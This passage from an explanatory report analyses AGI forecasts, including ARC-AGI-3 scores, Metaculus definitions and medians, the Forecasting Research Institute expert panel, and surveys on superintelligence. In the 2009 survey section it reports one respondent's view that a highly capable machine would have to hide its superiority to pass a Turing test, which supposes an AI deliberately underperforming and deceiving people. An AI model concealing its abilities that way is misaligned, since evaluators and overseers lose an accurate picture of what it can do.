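A high score could also come from training on similar puzzles. The foundation thinks this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Developers could use a model to invent new tasks, attempt them and check the answers, then train it on the successful attempts. If they repeated this millions of times, few tasks in the real test would be unlike those the model had trained on.

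The foundation found a hint of this in Google's Gemini 3. The model was given the tasks as grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or which colour each number stands for. But in its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses. This is good evidence that it was trained on ARC-AGI data, though it doesn't show how much the data raised its score.

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make such preparation harder. Its private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. These precautions don't stop a company from inventing thousands of games in the same general style, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did so unless it discloses how it trained Astra.

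The scoring wouldn't reveal this either, because it counts only actions taken in the game. Under Chollet's definition, all of a system's earlier practice would count against it. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average, but this doesn't show that it learns more from less experience overall. Astra was also expensive. Its best run cost about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed.

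There is still a decent case that Astra's ability is new. The foundation had wrongly expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games. Astra kept track of each game in a compact notation it invented as it played, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, calls the model a step change both in solving new environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so.

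o3 scored 53% on the first version in the series but only 3% on the second. Part of that drop was due to harder tasks, which also took people about ten times as long. When the third version appeared, the best models scored below 1% on games that most people don't find especially hard. Models had apparently become good at one format without becoming equally good at others. If Astra did well on a format first published after its training ended, that would therefore be strong evidence of flexibility, whereas a score near zero would suggest that practice better explains its earlier results.

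The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is seldom true of real work. The foundation says its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and it expects to need new ones as that gap changes. Although failing such a test is good evidence that a system isn't flexible in the way people are, passing it removes only one reason to doubt that the system is.

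### Does generality depend on the choice of tasks?

All these measures depend on a choice of tasks, and one objection is that flexibility therefore has no meaning as an absolute property. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a system can be general only relative to a set of tasks, a rule for how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance and a limit on resources. Without these, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, so it is neither true nor false. He rejects "human-level" as a definition because people differ so much and are themselves adapted to a narrow range of tasks. "Able to solve any problem" is no better, since there are problems that no computer program can solve.

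Majumdar is right that the choice can't be avoided. Even Legg and Hutter's measure, which covers every computable environment, depends on the programming language used to set the weights. But most useful properties also depend on choices like this. A car's fuel economy depends on the roads and the driver, but buyers can still compare cars if the testers state the conditions. If one system learns faster than another on almost every reasonable collection of tasks, it makes sense to call that system more flexible.

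He also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being AGI. This is true if AGI is defined by a pass mark, but it isn't very worrying. Suppose AGI requires success on 95% of tasks, and a system manages 95.5%. If someone replaces 1% of the tasks with ones it can't do, its success rate falls to about 94.5% and it no longer counts as AGI, although it is almost as useful as before. More generally, if scores run from 0 to 1, changing 1% of the mix can't change the average by more than 0.01.

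The objection is stronger when every task changes slightly. A system might solve a thousand problems and then fail all of them after someone rewords the questions, so its average score would fall to zero even though each problem is nearly the same. Whether this happens is an empirical question, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions when testing AI.

Majumdar also claims that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. Forecasters don't need such a procedure, because they can test a system on a sample of tasks. If it passes all 300 tasks chosen at random from an agreed collection, we can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the rest. The difficulty is agreeing on the collection. A forecast that flexible AI will arrive by 2035 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the system has to learn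 and how much practice and help it may have.

### Why abilities are uneven

AI researchers often call the uneven abilities of present systems "jagged". For example, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for remembering a conversation from the day before. This is partly because training works best where a program can check the answers. The ARC Prize Foundation adds that current reasoning models must also have learned enough about a field to do well in it. It considers the word "jagged" imprecise because it thinks these models' abilities still depend on the tasks developers trained them on.

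A model's strengths can also hide its weaknesses, an effect Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model that can't store new memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time it starts. This works for a short project, but becomes slow and unreliable once the record covers weeks of work. Similarly, a model that often misremembers facts can look them up, but searching a database doesn't teach it how a particular office works.

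A system can therefore have either human-level performance or flexibility without the other. Developers can raise a system's performance by collecting examples and building automatic checks for one field after another, and it may match people in each field without getting better at learning the next. Another system might work out unfamiliar games faster than people but forget what it learned when the session ends, and lack the specialised knowledge needed for most jobs.

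Opus 4.6 seems to be of the first kind, although comparing its software results with its 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 is not quite fair. METR gave it software with tools for the programming tasks, while the ARC Prize Foundation gave it only its own previous replies. With more support, it would probably have done better at some of the games. Astra is closer to the second kind. It beat the human baseline on most levels, but none of the six leading models in Hong's later trial met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

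Flexibility would affect how human-level AI arrives. If developers have to prepare systems separately for each field, AI will reach human level in one occupation after another, and occupations with little data or no clear way to check the work could take much longer. If a system can learn a new job about as quickly as a person can, the remaining occupations could follow within a few years of each other.

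## How forecasts of general AI change with the definition

Two large forecasting projects define general AI differently. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, a single system has to pass four tests. For an expert panel at the Forecasting Research Institute, AI has to outperform very good professionals at almost all desk work. In July 2026 the Metaculus date was October 2032, while the panel's answers from that spring imply an even chance by about 2057. The definitions differ enough to explain much of that gap, but perhaps not all of it, because two groups of forecasters have also given dates 20 years apart for nearly the same target.

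### Two sets of tests

Metaculus has an easier and a harder question about general AI. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, by a user called Anthony (2020), sets four fairly modest tests. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), sets four different tests. Manifold, a prediction-market site, runs a copy of the harder question with the same title and rules.

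| Question | What the system must do | What this mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a typed Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an old chatbot award | Conversation |
| Weakly general | Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to (Winograd schemas) | Common sense in language |
| Weakly general | Match a 75th-percentile student in SAT mathematics, using images of the exam pages | Mathematics |
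| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Learning a game |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to unmask it | Conversation |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions | Robotics |
| General | Average 90% on a large set of questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each | Breadth of knowledge |
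| General | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Coding |

Both questions require a single unified system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car. This rules out a fleet of single-job machines, which could meet the definition of full automation of labour. But a developer could train one network on exam questions, then pronouns, then the Atari game, and the resulting system would be unified without being any better at learning a fourth task.

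Only the Atari condition limits how much practice the system gets, and the harder question doesn't include that condition. A system could therefore be "general" without being "weakly general". The easier milestone will probably still come first, but the definitions don't guarantee that order.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the harder question is both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind other fields, so a system that could do remote jobs or help with scientific research might fail for years because it couldn't build the car. But none of the tests involves a long project or an original discovery, so a system that passed them all might still be unable to do most remote jobs. The 2032 forecast could therefore be too late or too early for human-level AI at desk work.

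The conversation tests are also harder than they look. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four weak conditions because it is the only one in which somebody tries to make the system fail. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests. A two-hour test with hostile judges is harder. A judge could ask for something that developers train their models to refuse, and the system would fail because of company policy, however well it could talk.

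### Always two years away

The next table gives the Metaculus medians at several dates. Where a row has two dates, the first belongs to the weakly general forecast and the second to the general one.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | About 12 years |
| December 2024 and February 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 | 3 years 4 months |
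| July and August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 | 5 years 2 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| Spring 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 | 4 years 5 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |

In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in two years, and in July 2026 they still expected it in about two years. A predicted date can move later like this without anyone making a mistake. If an event has a constant chance of about 3% a month, its median date stays about two years away until it happens.

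But AI systems improved over those 19 months. A likelier explanation is that somebody has to show that a single system passes all four tests, and developers have little reason to do so. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that three different models had each met one of the conditions by February 2026, leaving only the Atari game. This is a second-hand account of a social media post, and it describes three separate models rather than a single system. Still, if he is roughly right, the date now depends less on general ability than on whether anyone tests a model on a game from the 1980s.

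The forecast date for general AI has moved much further than the date for weakly general AI. In 2020 general AI was expected to be 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected it in April 2030, but by October their date was more than three years later. By March 2026 it was slightly earlier again, at September 2032. Since October 2022, the weakly general date has gone from 2028 to 2026 and back to 2028, so the gap between the two dates has narrowed from twelve years to four almost entirely because the general AI date is now earlier.

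The gap between the two medians is not a forecast of the time between the milestones. Forecasters are also very unsure of both dates, especially the one for general AI. In July 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI ran from December 2025 to May 2030. A month later, the middle half of the forecast for general AI ran from November 2027 to December 2041.

The harder question mainly adds a robot and a tougher Turing test, so the gap doesn't measure steps towards superhuman AI either. In October 2025, Metaculus also forecast the lag between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, with a median of 32.8 months and a middle half from about nine months to eleven years. Adding that median to October 2027 gives the middle of 2030, three years before the date for general AI. Adding medians is unreliable, and only 332 people forecast the lag, compared with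 about 1,800 for general AI. But if the order is right, Metaculus users expected superintelligence before one system could build the car and pass the other tests.

### Outperforming professionals

The institute's panel forecasts a target much closer to ordinary work. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. The researchers found no systematic differences between these groups' forecasts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

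In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two criteria. First, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that the professional performs. Second, it must cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

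A footnote in the same announcement describes a different test, in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher standard by using the best human instead of a 90th-percentile professional, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. The main text gives much more detailed criteria and is probably closer to what panellists read. The discrepancy matters most when comparing the result with a forecast of superhuman AI, since a system that beats the best people at most desk work is some way towards that.

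The 90% allowance makes the target easier to meet than HLMI's requirement of "every task". A system could fail at a tenth of a lawyer's tasks and still qualify. But it has to reach 90% in every desk-based occupation, so one difficult occupation could delay AGI by years. The cost limit probably matters much less. If the cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a system that costs five times as much as a person will cost the same about 14 months later.

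A system could meet either this target or the Metaculus one without meeting the other. It might outperform lawyers and accountants but be unable to assemble a model car. Another system could build the car, answer exam questions and pass for human in conversation, but be incapable of running a six-month project.

### From a conditional date to an overall one

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's best-known date, 2050, is the median forecast if that happens, so it excludes the other 20%, which covers AGI after 2100 and no AGI at all. To include those cases, we multiply each conditional probability by 80%.

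| By the end of | Probability if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability must reach 62.5% (50/80). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall probability would reach 50% around 2057 or 2058 if the conditional probability rises evenly between those years. It probably rises a little faster at first, so the date would be slightly earlier. By the same method, the overall probability reaches 75% around 2090, but the panel gave no date between 2065 and 2100 to check this against.

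Metaculus forecasters consider very late dates much less likely than the panel does. In August 2025 they gave general AI only a 1.4% chance of arriving after 2199. Comparing the panel's date of 2050 with the Metaculus date of 2032 therefore understates how much the two groups differ, because the 2050 date excludes a fifth of the panel's forecast.

The conversion is approximate because it multiplies two medians as if the same person had given both. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 30%, 50% and 70% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' individual probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 28.5%, 40% and 35%, so the true median is 35%.

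This error disappears if the people most confident of AGI also expect it soonest, because the same person then gives the middle answer to both questions. That pattern seems more natural than the one in the example, so the real error may be small, but confirming this would require the individual answers.

### Forecasting the panel's verdict

Panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not whether it would exist. This lets the institute score the forecasts without deciding for itself what counts as AGI. It also makes distant forecasts rather odd, because the institute planned to run its monthly surveys until 2028, and somebody who answers "2050" has to imagine what a much later panel would say.

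Panellists had already answered a similar question in 2025, after reading descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could outcompete any software engineer and finish years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues first reported that experts gave, on average, a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario, but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The report used averages because each person's three answers add up to 100%, so the averages do too, whereas medians might not.

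The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the report mixed up three quantities: the chance of rapid progress, the chance that the panel will call progress rapid, and the share of panellists who will do so. Someone might put the chance of rapid progress at 23%, the chance that the panel would recognise it at 90%, and the chance that the panel would call progress rapid when it wasn't at 20%. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 23% × 90% plus 77% × 20%, or about 36%.

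The share of votes is different again. Suppose the same person expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% otherwise. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities, again about 36%. With absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely share. Conversely, on the same assumptions, someone who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only a 4% chance.

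Few people will have done this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread the question, and others probably did too. So the 23% may combine answers to three different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the format because a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored without a judge, and because it trusts the panel as a whole more than any one member. One of the paper's authors also thought that the mistake did not greatly affect the results, since several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood but wanted the institute to ask directly for the probability of rapid progress as well. This seems right, because one question alone can't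 show whether a person doubts that progress will be rapid or doubts the panel.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option to choose. The institute replied that the question asked only for the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower.

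The AGI question of 2026 is better because it asks for a probability, not a share of votes, but the answer still depends on how much a forecaster trusts the panel. Suppose a forecaster thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether or not AGI exists. If they believe AGI has an 80% chance of existing by some date, they should forecast a 74% chance of a "yes" verdict. If they believe the chance is 10%, they should forecast 18%, and if they believe it is 50%, they should forecast 50%. Doubts about the panel would therefore make forecasts overstate the chance of AGI in the near future and understate it in the long run. They would hardly change the date at which forecasts reach 50%, unless the panel was much more likely to make one kind of mistake than the other.

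### Social impact by 2040

In the same survey, panellists forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which compares technologies by their importance. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards.

| Level and example | Experts, average | Superforecasters, average |
|---|---|---|
| 8, "technology of the century" (electricity) | 35% | 34% |
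| 9, "technology of the millennium" (agriculture) | 24% | 23% |
| 10, "technology of the epoch" (the rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |

These forecasts had risen since the panel first answered the question in 2025. Among people who took part both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

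Experts gave a 35% chance to the top two levels of impact combined. This is close to a forecast of transformative AI as Holden Karnofsky defines it, which is AI that brings a change at least as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Yet the panel's answers on AGI imply only about a 22% chance of AGI by 2040. Some of the difference is statistical, because the impact figures are averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the AGI figures are medians. Some panellists may also have had a smaller change in mind, since Murphy and colleagues give the printing press as an example of a technology of the millennium. But both forecasts could also be right, because AI that does 80% of the tasks in every office job could transform the economy without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

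The impact forecasts provide much less information about a singularity-like regime, because they measure the size of a change, not whether progress is speeding up. Electricity reached level 8 over several decades without any runaway process, and AI might reach level 9 in the same way. Conversely, an intelligence explosion that began in 2039 might have had little effect on society by 2040. Level 10 is the most relevant, because it is hard to see how AI could matter as much as the rise of humans without becoming superhuman. Even so, an 11% chance of level 10 does not imply an 11% chance of an explosion. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a survey in which the institute asked separately about AI that speeds up AI research.

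Forecasts of economic growth are a little more informative, because growth is a rate. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public estimated growth in scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. According to Klement's summary in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, even in the rapid scenario, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year. An economy growing at a steady 4% doubles about every 18 years, so most respondents evidently didn't expect rapid AI progress to lead to a runaway economy. They might still have expected AI research to speed up, with the economy taking much longer to respond.

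### What the 2022 tournament found

The clearest evidence of how much forecasts depend on their target comes from a tournament that the institute ran in 2022. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines with the institute, reports forecasts for several targets, some of them from a survey of participants shortly after the tournament.

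| Target | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes four tests (median date) | 2060 | 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists, by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has an equally profound effect, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| "Transformative AI" (world output at least 15% above its previous peak), by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

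The four tests were the same as in the harder Metaculus question, except that Montezuma's Revenge replaced the model car. Superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a system would pass them by 2060. In a later survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AI would be able to replace human labour by 2070, and a 3.8% chance of explosive growth by then. The comparison is rough, because just over 30 superforecasters estimated when the tests would be passed, while 78 answered the later survey. Even so, a typical superforecaster seems to have thought that a system could pass all four tests and still be far from replacing people. 80,000 Hours says the same about the Metaculus version.

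Forecasts also depend on what an event is called. The follow-up survey included the growth threshold twice, once as the definition of transformative AI and once as a plain question about the world economy. Superforecasters gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070 when it was called transformative AI, but only 3% by 2100 in the economic question. Experts gave it 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. An event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, so the label "transformative AI" apparently made it seem more plausible.

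The tournament also shows how much forecasts depend on who makes them. When it closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median for the harder question was 2040. The superforecasters' median was 2060, even though their version didn't require a robot. Unless the Atari game is harder than building the car, the difference in definitions can't explain their later date, so the 20-year gap must come mostly from the forecasters and their methods.

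Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. It defined AGI as a system that could pass a Turing test against a person in the top 5% who had experts to consult. This is not the Metaculus definition, although 80,000 Hours says Samotsvety used that one. 80,000 Hours says the same of superforecasters, which is nearly true.

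Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* apparently covers the same 2025 survey, with a median of 2030 for HLMI, that the AI Futures Project described as asking only about cognitive tasks. But Epoch AI quotes the same "every task" wording that AI Impacts used, which seems to include physical work. If so, excluding physical work can't explain why these forecasters expected HLMI twelve years earlier than the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024. The likelier reason is who took part, since most of the 421 forecasters came from social media and a newsletter about AI.

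So far, AI progress has been closer to what the groups with earlier dates expected. *Assessing near-term accuracy*, the institute's follow-up to the tournament, scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

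These results are a good reason to doubt the superforecasters' date of 2060 for the four tests. They are a weaker reason to move the panel's date of about 2057 for AGI, because fast progress over a few years doesn't show how long the last few occupations will take. The panel's superforecasters had become much less cautious by spring 2026, with a median of 2047 if AGI comes before 2100. Without that condition, their date would be several years later, perhaps close to the 2060 that tournament forecasters had given for the four tests, but AGI is a much harder target.

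## Superhuman AI in expert surveys

Some surveys ask experts when superhuman AI will arrive. Others ask them to suppose that human-level AI exists, and then ask how likely far more capable machines are to follow within a set number of years. The answers are mostly compatible, though the headline findings can seem to conflict. Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts think superintelligence is "likely to come in a few decades", whereas 92.5% of respondents to a 2016 survey said it was more than 25 years away or would never come. The typical expert has put the chance of going from human-level to superhuman AI within two years at about 10%, and within 30 years at 50% or more.

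### The 2009 conference survey

An early survey to include superhuman AI as a separate milestone took place at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington, DC, in March 2009. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) describe questioning 21 participants, 17 of whom were doing AI research. They asked when AI would pass a Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grader (aged about nine), do science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and become superhuman.

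Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, give the median dates for the first three.

| Milestone | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade schooling | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a median of 2045 for superhuman AI, the same year as for Nobel-quality science and only five years later than for the Turing test.

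Respondents agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as another milestone. They disagreed about the order of the other three. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that could do such science would have to hide its superiority to pass for a person. Another thought that better language software might pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a child. In their journal paper on the survey, *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) also stress how strongly the experts disagreed about timing and order.

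Much of the agreement about superhuman AI follows from the meaning of "superhuman", so it is less informative than it looks. A machine that surpassed people in general could presumably also do a nine-year-old's schoolwork and Nobel-quality science. Only passing the Turing test could plausibly come later, if nobody had taught the machine to imitate human failings.

The respondents were also split, which the median of 2045 doesn't show. According to a blog post about the survey, also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), 11 respondents expected superhuman AI by the 2040s and nine answered "never". The median of 21 answers is the 11th-earliest, so if two of those 11 respondents had answered "never" instead, the median would have been "never" too. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of people interested in AGI, the 95% margin of error for the median would run from the sixth-earliest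 answer to the 16th, which was "never".

The AGI-09 respondents weren't a random sample of AI researchers, either. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* points out that people who attend a conference on building general AI are probably selected for optimism about it. A poll at a 2006 conference on AI's fiftieth anniversary asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 respondents, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

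A larger online survey in 2007 had the same problem. The entrepreneur Bruce Klein asked "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" and got 888 answers, with a median between 2030 and 2050. Sandberg and Bostrom describe his respondents as mostly AI optimists. His wording also left open how far AI had to surpass people, so a machine slightly better than a typical person would have counted. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists it as a survey about human-level AI.

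### What Müller and Bostrom's experts expected to follow

In their 2012–13 survey, Müller and Bostrom first asked when HLMI would exist, meaning a machine that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to choose from a menu of percentages how likely it was that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within two years and within 30. The table gives the medians.

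| Group | Responses | HLMI 50% likely by | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Two conferences on AGI and its impacts | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
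| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The 75% in the bottom row, which people usually quote, isn't close to the median of any group. Three groups had medians between 50% and 60%, and the AGI conference participants had a median of 90%. Because the AGI participants were much more willing to reply, they supplied 42% of the responses and pulled the overall figure up. If the probability rises evenly between the two dates, it reaches 50% after about 15 years for the AGI group and after 30 years for the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom's summary, that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, therefore describes the AGI group much better than the most-cited authors.

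It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. AI Impacts notes that people tend to join projects they already think are promising and to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers work on the problems closest to human-level AI, so they may know more about it.

Opinions also varied widely. The standard deviation of the 30-year answers was 35 percentage points, out of a possible maximum of about 50. Across all respondents, the mean probability was 19% for two years and 62% for 30 years, so a minority must have given very high probabilities to a jump within two years, and another minority very low ones to any jump within 30.

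Refusals to take part may also have skewed the replies. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out what people like him thought, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer, but only three did. Two of the three belonged to the group of most-cited authors, and they expected HLMI earlier than that group's median. This is slightly reassuring, but three people are too few to show whether refusals skewed the replies, and the comparison covered only the date of HLMI.

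Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, suspected that the AGI participants had made Müller and Bostrom's dates too early. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) used the same definition of HLMI and got a median of 2061 from 200 authors at two general AI conferences. Readers of a news article gave 2039, almost the same date as Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave. Walsh didn't ask what would follow HLMI, so his survey can't show whether the AGI group's short lag was also unusual.

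The two sets of answers give rough dates for superintelligence if we assume that the lag doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives and that probabilities rise evenly between the points respondents gave. The probability of superintelligence then reaches 50% around 2070 for all respondents combined and in the late 2050s for the AGI group. The most-cited authors gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2070 and superintelligence a 50% chance of following within 30 years, which implies at least a 45% chance of superintelligence by 2100. Extending this estimate would require their probabilities for longer lags, which the survey didn't collect.

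So "likely to come in a few decades" overstates these results. On these figures, superintelligence became more likely than not nearly six decades after the survey, and the researchers with the strongest publication records were even more doubtful. The survey's definition was also fairly easy to meet, since machines had to greatly surpass people only in most professions, whereas Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence requires this in virtually all domains of interest.

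### Etzioni's question about a date

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni also thought that Müller and Bostrom's results might depend on whom they asked. In March 2016 he sent a short survey to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and 80 replied. According to Walsh, the respondents included leading figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks.

Etzioni gave respondents four options for when "we" will achieve superintelligence. He defined it as an intellect that far outstrips even the most brilliant people in almost every area, from science to social skills and wisdom, so it was a harder target than the one in Müller and Bostrom's question.

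| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of respondents | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni presented the results in an article titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". But two-thirds of respondents chose an option that covers both 2042 and the year 3000, so someone who thought superintelligence very likely by 2050 would have given the same answer as someone who thought it barely possible in a thousand years.

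Etzioni's results don't contradict Müller and Bostrom's, though people have cited them as if they did. On the same rough assumptions as before, Müller and Bostrom's respondents as a whole gave superintelligence about a one-in-six chance by 2041, 25 years after Etzioni's survey. For the most-cited authors, the figure was about 8%. Anyone with either view would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Walsh suggests instead comparing Etzioni's answers with the dates by which HLMI was 90% likely, and also finds them similar. He adds that the ambiguous question and broad options make it hard to conclude much.

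A quarter of the fellows answered "never", but it isn't clear what they were rejecting. Some may have thought human-level AI impossible. Others may have expected it but doubted that machines would go far beyond people in wisdom or social skills. The arrival of human-level AI would disprove the first group's reason for answering "never", but would give the second group little reason to change their minds about superintelligence.

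### Three questions from AI Impacts

AI Impacts has asked much larger samples what would follow HLMI, which it defines more strictly, as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks how likely AI is to be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. It also asks about a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress worldwide over the same two periods.

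The third question is about an argument for an intelligence explosion. According to the argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. This feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Respondents estimate how likely this argument is to be "broadly correct". Grace and colleagues report the following medians.

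| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions, within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress, within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The intelligence-explosion argument is broadly correct | About even (41–60%) | About even (41–60%) | About even (41–60%) |

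The AI Impacts figures for vastly better machines are close to those from Müller and Bostrom's three less enthusiastic groups and well below the 90% from the AGI conferences. This is a good reason to think 75% is too high as a summary of what AI researchers in general believed. However, the surveys' wording differs in two ways that should have opposite effects on the estimates. AI Impacts measures from a more advanced kind of HLMI, which should make the next step quicker, but it requires machines to be vastly better at all professions, not just most.

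Respondents thought a dramatic speed-up more likely than vastly superhuman AI, at both two and 30 years. Someone who gave the 2023 medians for 30 years would have to assign at least a 20% chance to a speed-up without vastly superhuman machines. That view is coherent because if machines could do every scientist's job for less money, companies could run millions of them, and research could move much faster even if no single machine was far better than a good scientist. The answers therefore support forecasting the level of ability and the rate of progress separately.

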